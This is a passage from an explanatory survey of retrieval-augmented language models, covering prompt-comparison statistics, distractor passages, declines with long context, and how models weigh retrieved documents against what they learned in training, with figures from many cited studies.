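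The M-RAG results come from 200 questions per dataset. For the F1 scores in the sorting table, the formula puts the margin at no more than about 2.5 to 3.5 points, depending on the score. Sun and colleagues report much smaller margins, mostly below half a point, but those measure how much the score changed when they ran the same questions five times, not how much it would change with new questions.

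Running both prompts on the same questions gives a sharper comparison. Some questions are easy and some are hard under either prompt, and these cancel out. Only the questions on which the prompts disagree affect the result:

```
difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
```

Here b is the number of questions that only the new prompt gets right, and c is the number that only the old one gets right. Suppose the old prompt scores 70% on 500 questions and the new one 73%. The evidence depends on how often they disagree:

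| Only new prompt right | Only old prompt right | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 75 | 60 | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

The difference is about 2.6 standard errors in the top row, which is unlikely to be chance, and 1.3 in the bottom row, which could easily be chance. The two average scores are the same in both rows, so readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only averages.

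McNemar's test makes this comparison for answers scored right or wrong. Sclar and colleagues used it on 1,000 questions per task to check reversals between models. Among the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, 76% were statistically significant in both directions. For scores with partial credit, such as F1, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test questions, with repeats allowed, and counts how often the better prompt still scores higher.

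When many prompts are tried, part of the spread in their scores is noise. If ten equally good prompts each had an independent error of 2 points, the best would beat the worst by about 6 points on average. Testing them all on the same questions narrows this gap, because the prompts then share much of their error, but does not eliminate it. Anyone who picks the best of ten prompts should test it again on questions not used to choose it.

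### Remedies and their costs

**Averaging over prompts.** A program can ask the model the same question in several ways and combine the answers. Sadrieh describes an earlier method, Ask Me Anything, in which a combination of imperfect prompts outperformed a single hand-tuned one. This makes sense if different wordings fail on different questions. Using five wordings takes five runs, although software can reuse its work on the passages if they come first and only the question's wording changes. A simple vote can combine short answers but not long explanations.

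**Reordering passages** adds almost no computation, but the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues give little reason to expect a benefit in ordinary search. Questions that need several passages may be an exception. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) reports that models without fine-tuning for the task were affected by the distance between relevant documents but not by their order, so keeping those documents together may help. *Found in the Middle* (2024) instead corrects the model's attention for the effect of position, which allowed the model to use relevant passages in the middle of the prompt, but this method requires access to the model's internals.

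**Prompt optimization.** A program can also search for a prompt that scores well. Sclar and colleagues needed 40,000 model runs to find the best and worst of 320 formats for each task, which cost less than $10 per task on average with GPT-3.5. The search needs questions with known answers, and it may have to be repeated for a new model because good formats don't reliably carry over. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested a program that rewrites prompts with more precise terms and explicit instructions. In the best case, it reduced the variance in performance on code generation by 40.7%, but such rewriting can add information as well as change the form.

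Training a model on many wordings of a prompt adds no work per question afterwards, but it changes the weights, so it isn't an option for someone using a frozen model. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several versions of this training on models with up to 8 billion weights. In the smallest Llama model, using one wording per training batch raised the worst prompt's score from 0.21 to 0.36 on a measure of text overlap. Across the methods they tested, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance.

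## What happens as more text is put in the prompt?

Some current models accept a million tokens, enough for several novels, so a developer could put a whole collection of documents in the prompt and skip the search. But accuracy often falls as the prompt grows. The model may miss the evidence or take a wrong answer from a distractor. Even when it can find the right evidence, it may reason worse because the prompt is long.

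### How passages compete for attention

An attention head's shares add up to 1, so every added passage takes some attention away from the others. Suppose a prompt contains one relevant passage and N distractors, and treat each passage as a single token. If the relevant passage's score is Δ higher than each distractor's, the formula for attention gives it this share:

```
share = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + N) = 1 / (1 + N · exp(−Δ))
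```

A passage about baking has little in common with a question about the 2017 Chess World Cup, so its score should be far below the relevant passage's. A passage about the 2005 contest is a near miss and should score much closer. With invented values of 5 and 2 for Δ, the relevant passage's share is:

| Distractors | Unrelated (Δ = 5) | Near misses (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
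| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.007 |

In this example, ten near misses receive more attention than a hundred unrelated passages. A real model has many heads and layers, so this is only a sketch, but it suggests why near misses do more harm than unrelated text and why enough unrelated text can also matter.

### Near misses and random passages

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, compared the two kinds of distractor on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They put the gold passage right before the question and added other passages in front of it. The near misses were the highest-ranked search results that didn't contain the answer, and the random passages came from anywhere in Wikipedia. Llama-2-7B got these percentages right:

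| Added passages | Near misses | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding a single near miss lowered the score by 14 points. Random passages did less harm, and adding 14 of them raised the score slightly. One question asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the gold passage said that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. Llama-2 wrongly answered "Han Solo" when given the gold passage alone or with near misses, but correctly answered "Lando Calrissian" when random passages came before the gold passage.

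The apparent benefit of random text came mostly from the test's design. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced both results using the original prompt, which asked for at most five tokens, and the original software, which cut answers off after 15 tokens. Llama-3-8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The first score was low largely because the model gave placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, as answers.

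The researchers then used the model's proper chat format, removed the limit from the instruction and allowed 100 tokens. Llama-3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across five models, adding the 14 passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Qwen2.5 still gained 2 points from the random passages when the instruction was worded differently, but there is little reason to add random text on purpose.

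Mazuryk and colleagues didn't repeat the near-miss test with the better prompt. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that near misses harm newer models. It tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights and sorted passages by distracting effect, the same measure as in the tests of passage order. Adding one weak distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding one hard distractor lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even the 70-billion-weight model, which lost the least to a hard distractor, lost 5.9 points.

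Near misses also do harm because, unlike unrelated passages, they can offer a plausible wrong answer. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distractor called it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Near misses cause trouble for stronger models too, at least on an artificial task. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others to search a list of random words, about 128,000 tokens long, for five neighboring words in alphabetical order. In a harder version, the list also contained eight runs with just one pair of words out of order. The arrangement of these decoys greatly affected accuracy. But checking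 alphabetical order is different from reading documents, so the results don't show how often near misses cause errors in ordinary use.

### Why accuracy levels off

A longer list of search results is more likely to contain the answer, but the model may not benefit much. Cuconasu and colleagues measured both with Llama-2 and a neural retriever:

| Passages retrieved | Answer somewhere in them | Model's answer right | Ratio |
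|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 16.2% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 35.7% | 18.7% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 47.8% | 18.7% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 60.9% | 21.1% | 0.35 |

Going from one passage to ten made the answer available for another 36% of questions, but the model answered only another 5% correctly. The ratio of the second gain to the first is a rough measure of how well the model uses what search finds. It is somewhat generous because Llama-2 could answer 11% of the questions from memory. The restrictive prompt also lowered all the scores.

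One more passage changes accuracy by roughly:

```
gain = n · r − h
```

Adding a passage improves accuracy when n × r is greater than h, where n is the share of questions for which the new passage is the first to contain the answer, r is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and h is the share of questions on which the passage turns a right answer into a wrong one. Between four and ten passages, n averages about 2.2%. If r is one half, the benefit is about 1.1 percentage points, so the passage does more harm than good if h is above about 1.1%.

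A better retriever may not solve the problem of distracting passages, because the ones it returns tend to be more harmful. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the wrong passages in the top five more distracting. A passage that both the retriever and the reranker score as relevant, even though it lacks the answer, is likely to mislead the language model too.

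Cuconasu and colleagues concluded that three to five retrieved passages worked best, with random text filling the rest of the window. That number is a poor guide for current systems because it comes from older models and a prompt that distorted the results. The best number depends on how often the search ranks the answer low and how easily the model is misled, both of which a developer can measure.

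### Length without distractors

Adding passages makes the prompt both longer and more distracting. To separate these effects, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits short problems into evidence and a question, then puts filler between them. The evidence stays in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models usually find it easily.

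There were four tasks:

- **Variable sums.** The evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- **GSM8K** has school math problems. Here the evidence included reasoning steps as well as the problem description.
- **MMLU** has exam questions with four possible answers.
- **HumanEval** asks for a short computer program that fits a description.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to repeat the evidence and the question exactly. A single difference counted as a failure, so this was a strict test of whether the model could find the text. With essays filling the prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B passed on 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, as many as with the short prompts. Its accuracy in answering the problems still fell by 24.2%.

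Essays might distract the model even if it can find the evidence, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Llama and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 spaces, and Llama lost 48% on variable sums. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that x2 was unknown and x3 couldn't be calculated.

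Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that attention could take nothing from it. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, just as in the short prompt, but their positions were still far apart. The table compares scores without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
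| Variable sums | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The most likely cause of these losses is the distance between the evidence and the question. Competition for attention can't explain them, because the masked tokens received no attention. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work on position biases that models acquire in training.

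Another experiment tested whether distance was the whole explanation by putting the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. This experiment removed the distance but let the model attend to the spaces, while the other removed competition for attention but kept the distance. Neither removed both, so the effect of "length alone" may be a combination of these two effects rather than a separate cause.

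The recitation check is also limited because a model that can copy the evidence when asked may not have attended to it properly when it gave a wrong answer.

The results for commercial models were uneven. These are the scores with no filler and with 30,000 blank tokens:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 100.0 → 100.0 | 90.2 → 85.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 → 80.8 | 95.3 → 89.3 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
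| MMLU | 82.4 → 81.4 | 82.2 → 14.6 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 → 65.2 | 90.2 → 85.4 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

GPT-4o and Gemini mostly lost little, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. Two of the Claude rows are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error. The variable-sums row is probably the wrong one, since every other model has a whole-number baseline on that task. The Claude model is listed as 3.7 in the paper's text but 3.5 in the table.

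Claude's 14.6 on MMLU is strange too, since guessing among four options would score 25. Claude probably failed to give a valid answer to many questions. Commercial models sometimes refused to repeat the evidence, so the researchers didn't run the recitation check on them. The case for a loss despite perfect retrieval therefore rests on two small open-weight models.

### Reciting the evidence first

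If a model can find the evidence in a long prompt but uses it badly, it can copy the evidence out and answer from the copy instead. Du and colleagues asked the model to recite everything relevant to the question, then put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt. Unlike ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this method removes the long text before the model answers.

For Mistral on GSM8K, with 26,250 tokens of essays, the method raised the score from 35.5 to 66.7. The researchers also tried it with GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established benchmark for long prompts. The gains there were at most 4 points. On the harder task, the scores were:

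| Prompt length | Direct answer | Recite, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| 32,000 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| 128,000 | 63.2 | 65.4 |

GPT-4o's score fell by about 8 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens with either method. So recitation helped at every length but did little to stop the decline. The remaining losses probably come from failing to find the right documents, which recitation can't fix. The method also requires running the model a second time, though the second prompt is short and so takes little compute.

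Models that search repeatedly have a related problem, because each search adds text to the prompt. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open-weight models on difficult search questions. As text accumulated, the models increasingly gave up or offered an answer they described as uncertain, long before the context window was full. Telling them to continue made almost no difference. On BrowseComp, the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended this way fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

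Hard questions also lead to longer searches, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the length caused the failures. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When the software deleted all but the latest search results, GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 65.6% to 80.2%. The model also used nearly twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain came from searching more. Xia and colleagues argue that models keep searching because their old failed attempts have been removed.

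### Declines up to a million tokens

The models that Du and colleagues tested are now old. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of newer ones. It compares 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on prompts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens, and covers eight abilities, such as finding passages, understanding code and learning from examples.

Its scores are averages over lengths. For each pair of neighboring lengths, the researchers average the two scores and weight the result by the distance between the lengths:

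```
average = Σ (L_{i+1} − L_i) · (s_i + s_{i+1}) / 2 / (L_n − L_0)
```

L_i is a prompt length and s_i is the score at that length. Each length is double the previous one, so the range from 512,000 to 1 million tokens makes up about half of the longer average.

Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, then 80, 60 and 40 at the next three lengths. Its average is 90 up to 128,000 tokens and about 64 up to 1 million, a decline of 29%, but its score at 1 million tokens is 56% lower than at 128,000. The published declines compare averages, so they can be much smaller than the drop at the longest length. A third of the overall score also comes from fixed-length tests, which are the same in both averages.

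| Model | Average, 8,000–128,000 | Average, 8,000–1 million | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The mean decline across all 26 models was 24.3%. Models that write out their reasoning usually declined less than those that don't, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

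Some of the decline occurred because the testing software cut out the middle of prompts that didn't fit a model's window. GLM-4.7 has a window of about 200,000 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues, so it never received the longest prompts in full. Its score at a single length fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. That drop shows that the model is unsuitable for such long prompts, but it doesn't measure how well the model uses text that fits.

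Some abilities also declined much more than others. On learning from examples, where the prompt contains many labeled examples and the model must label a new one, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.96 over the full range of lengths. Its average fell from 74.87 to 30.51 on document question answering, where the model only has to identify which passages contain the evidence. GLM-5's score also fell 80.6% on document question answering but did not fall on learning from examples.

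A likely reason is that labeled examples can substitute for one another. If the model misses some, others can still show the right label, but a question about a document may depend on one passage out of thousands. Similarly, cutting out the middle of a prompt could remove the only passage that matters while leaving plenty of examples.

A high score on one long-prompt task is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Huang and colleagues ranked GPT-5.2 third on basic operations, such as finding and combining information, at up to 128,000 tokens, but twelfth on more realistic tasks. On CL-bench, which tests whether models can apply new rules from a document, scores also fall as the material gets longer. Models newer than those in *ATLAS* may do better, but their advertised context window sizes aren't evidence that they do.

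### Searching a million tokens inside the prompt

If a model can take in a million tokens, it could in principle replace the retriever. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested this by putting a whole collection in the prompt and giving each document a numeric code. The model had to produce the code of the document that answered the question. The table shows how often the first choice was right on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions:

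| Documents | Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary neural retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| 10,000 | 16.2 | 20.2 |

Gemini had no special training for the task. Near misses, meaning wrong documents that resemble the right one, are a better explanation for its decline than a failure to handle a million tokens. The full collection contains the right document for each of 400 questions and 24 near misses per question, while the 500-document version contains all the right documents but only about 1% of the near misses. The retriever's score also fell almost as much as Gemini's, and the retriever turns each document into a vector separately, so the size of the collection can't affect how it processes a document.

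Length did cause a separate problem in a small model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained for this task. On HotpotQA, the model's score fell from 97.0 with 500 documents to 0.5 with 10,000, while the ordinary retriever's fell only from 99.0 to 79.5. On MS MARCO, the share of one attention layer's output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, although the total output shrank by only about a third. Information from wrong documents had replaced information from the right one, much as the formula for attention shares predicts.

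One remedy is to multiply the attention scores by s · log N, where N is now the number of documents and s is a constant. The relevant document's advantage then grows with the collection:

```
share ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − s·Δ))
```

If s · Δ is greater than 1, the share no longer shrinks towards zero. This change raised the score with 10,000 HotpotQA documents from 0.5 to 56.8. Another method, which raised it to 78.5, was a form of retrieval inside the model: it kept only the 256 best-scoring documents after the early layers. Both methods change how the model works and involved training, so someone who can only write prompts can't use them.

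In-prompt search may still be useful when ordinary retrievers can't represent what makes a document relevant. On LIMIT, a set of questions about short biographies that is hard for such retrievers, the small model with both changes found a correct document among 10,000 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary retriever. Both scores are too low for most uses, and keeping the processed documents in memory takes about a thousand times the space of the retriever's index.

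### A few passages or everything?

Retrieval is usually cheaper than filling the prompt. At $1 per million input tokens, a full million-token prompt costs $1 per question, while ten passages of 150 tokens cost 0.15 cents. Reusing the computation for documents that stay the same narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Putting every document in the prompt makes the most sense when the collection is small or the question depends on all of it. A model given only the ten best passages can't count how many of 200 complaints mention late delivery, or find a contradiction between two distant clauses of a contract. Search can also miss the only useful passage, which was the main problem in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. For a few dozen documents, including them all may be safer than searching.

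Retrieval is the better choice when the collection is large and one passage can answer the question. The developer can retrieve more passages than the answer should need, have the model copy out the relevant parts, and ask for the answer in a new prompt. This allows for some search errors and keeps the final prompt short, but the model can still copy text that seems relevant and doesn't answer the question.

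The choice between retrieval and the full text can also vary by question. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) proposes having the language model make that choice before any search.

Developers can test which problem affects their system by running the same questions with three prompts. The first contains only the gold evidence. The second adds unrelated text until the prompt is as long as it would be in use, and the third replaces that text with near misses, which are passages the system's retriever returned that are related to the question but don't answer it. If accuracy drops from the first prompt to the second, that suggests length is a problem, and a further drop with the third suggests distractors are too. If all three do well but the real system doesn't, the retriever is probably missing the evidence.

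## What does the model do when a document contradicts what it learned in training?

Suppose a model learned in training that Tbilisi hosted the 2017 Chess World Cup, but a retrieved passage gives Batumi instead. The model's memory may be faulty or out of date, or the passage may contain a mistake, a joke or a lie.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and lists two other kinds of conflict. Retrieved documents can contradict each other, and a model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so the model gives different answers when someone rephrases a question.

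### Building a conflict

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names. In a passage about the First World War, "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan", and the question was whom the US fought. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured how often it still gave the old answer:

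```
memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)
```

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original name, and p_s is the share that match the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers.

The researchers had trained the main model, T5, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, rather than leaving it frozen. The ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. So most of the memorized answers probably came from the question-answering training. For questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a reader model trained with several passages per question.

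In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight language models zero-shot. They suspected that swapping a name in a passage leaves clues to the original answer. When one altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each conflicting answer. One of these describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and places the royal palace there.

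With the new passages, models that had often kept their own answer after a name swap mostly gave the passage's answer. When the prompt contained two of these passages and none supporting the model's own answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The models were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the passages. The new passages were more coherent, but they also added invented support, such as a reference to an official government website.

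Newer models follow false claims with less support than that. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some of the subjects were obscure, but even for the most popular third of subjects, four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. One sentence is apparently enough in most cases if nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

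*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered the answers in documents by varying amounts, using almost 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. It multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or comical ones. In one case, GPT-4o's answer from training for a drug's maximum daily dose was 20 mg, but the correct dose was 30 mg. The model gave the document's figure when it was 30 or 45, but answered 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300.

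The first two columns of results cover cases where only the model's memory was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right:

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Took the document's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
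| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

Only two of the six models gave up correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's summary gives that rate for models in general. Claude Opus was the best at rejecting errors and almost the best at accepting corrections, so a model can do both well.

Swapping a name in a passage leaves other details that still point to the old answer, while writing a new passage removes those clues. Changing the answer by different degrees also varies how believable the claim is. A figure for how often models follow documents therefore means little without a description of the documents.

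### What a sensible reader would do

Suppose memory gives Tbilisi a chance of 0.8, and a source that is right 90% of the time gives Batumi. If these are the only possible answers and the source's errors are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(Batumi) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1)
          = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69
```

The first product is the chance that Batumi is correct and the source has it right. The second is the chance that Tbilisi is correct and the source has it wrong. A sensible reader would switch to Batumi but remain fairly unsure. With other numbers, the same reader would keep the remembered answer:

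| Confidence in Tbilisi | Source is right | Chance of Batumi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 0.37 |

With two possible answers, the model should follow the document exactly when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in the answer it recalls. Always trusting the document is therefore wrong in the last two rows, and always trusting memory is wrong in the first. If the remaining 0.2 of probability and the source's errors are spread evenly over many cities, Batumi's chance in the first row falls to about 0.64, still well above Tbilisi's.

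Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, proved a more general version. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If π is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule has an expected score of:

```
S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)
```

The rule's score is a straight line in π, running from S(0) when the document is wrong to S(1) when it is right. Someone who knows π can choose the best rule for each value, so a fixed rule only matches their score where it is the best choice and does worse everywhere else.

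The tests used facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) instead of passages. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts or let the model choose scored between 64 and 72 out of 100 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when the key fact was wrong. If the key fact were wrong half the time, these methods would average close to zero. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided the large losses, but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts.

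A large disagreement between the model's memory and a document doesn't show which is right. A method called AdaCAD gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly from memory and the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. Pham Van and Tran's own system requires the developer to supply a value, π. It beat the best alternative by up to 26 points, but only when they gave it the true value, which a developer would have to estimate from a sample of real search results.

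### What moves a model one way or the other

**Confidence.** In ClashEval, models followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate at which they followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. It is sensible to rely less on the document as confidence rises, but the models do so gradually, whereas the reader in the example switches from the document's answer to their own once their confidence exceeds the source's reliability.

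Wu and colleagues also tried using confidence to choose between answers. They ran the model with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the higher-ranked answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but its rate of wrongly keeping its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Most of the test documents contained errors, so relying more on the model's memory helps more here than it would with ordinary search results.

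Memory also has more influence when the model's own answer is already in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata had models answer first, then gave them the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with their answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time, down from 99.1% when it had not answered first. The subject's popularity also mattered more in this setting. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular.

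Models in ClashEval were less likely to follow a document the further its value was from the correct one. Longpre and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a number or date with a name. On questions with familiar answers, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. This is reasonable, because an absurd claim is much less likely to be true to begin with than a believable one. But it also means that a model is more likely to repeat a document's error in a dose if the error is small than if it is ridiculous.

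**Instructions.** Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, reworded the prompt so that the passage became someone's statement. The passage followed the words "Bob said", and the question ended with "in Bob's opinion". They used swapped names and tested a version of GPT-3.5 on questions it could answer from memory:

| Zero-shot prompt | Memorization ratio |
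|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 |
| Question adds "based on the given text" | 16.6 |
| Bob's statement and opinion | 11.0 |
| Bob's statement, plus an instruction to read it | 9.1 |

The model may remember who performed at the Super Bowl, but that doesn't tell it who performed in Bob's opinion, which depends on what Bob said. With true passages, the share of outputs containing the right answer fell only from 92.1% to 90.5%. The best prompt also helped when the passages didn't contain an answer, raising the share of "I don't know" responses from 30.6% to 87.8%, although there were only about 50 such questions.

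Worked examples could help or hurt. Adding up to 16 examples with false facts lowered the best prompt's ratio from 9.1% to 3.0%, but adding ordinary examples raised it to 29.3%. A model can answer ordinary examples from memory, so they don't show that it should follow the passage when the two conflict.

A prompt that makes the model follow the passage works just as well when the passage is wrong. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested this with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a language model wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. The ordinary prompt told models to give the answer they believed if their knowledge contradicted the passage. Another prompt, Verify, told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. These results are for events before the models' training ended:

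| Model | False answers accepted, ordinary | False answers accepted, Verify | True passage, ordinary | True passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

The last two columns show how often each model answered correctly when given a true passage. Asking the models to check the passage made both results worse for all five. A well-written false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the models often refused to answer from true passages.

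Telling the model to give the passage priority probably caused most of the increase in accepted false answers. On 902 more recent questions, o4-mini accepted 82.3% of false answers with the ordinary prompt, 95.6% with Verify, and 97.3% with a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either instruction.

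A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that Verify had turned into false ones. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than a percentage point. But those questions were about past events with fixed answers, so what the model had learned was unlikely to be out of date. The same instruction could do harm on questions about prices or officeholders, whose answers change. It also can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of false answers on the recent questions.

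### Documents that contradict each other

Xie and colleagues also gave models passages on both sides. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA:

| Passages for memory : against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 : 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 : 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 |

One study describes a strong confirmation bias, meaning that models prefer evidence that agrees with what they learned in training. GPT-4 fits this description, but when ChatGPT was given one passage supporting its learned answer and one contradicting it, it chose the contradicting answer slightly more often. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama-2-7B gave its learned answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

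Following the majority makes sense only if the sources are independent. In the chess example, a second independent source that also gives Batumi and is also right 90% of the time would raise the probability that Batumi is correct from 0.69 to 0.95. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 0.69.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this distinction. The dataset has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. In one experiment, every document in the prompt opposed the model's initial answer. The documents were either different web texts or paraphrases of a single one, up to ten in all. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model changed its answer:

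| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models, although they should have less effect because they add no evidence. For Llama, different documents changed more answers when there were only one or two. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than text taken from web pages.

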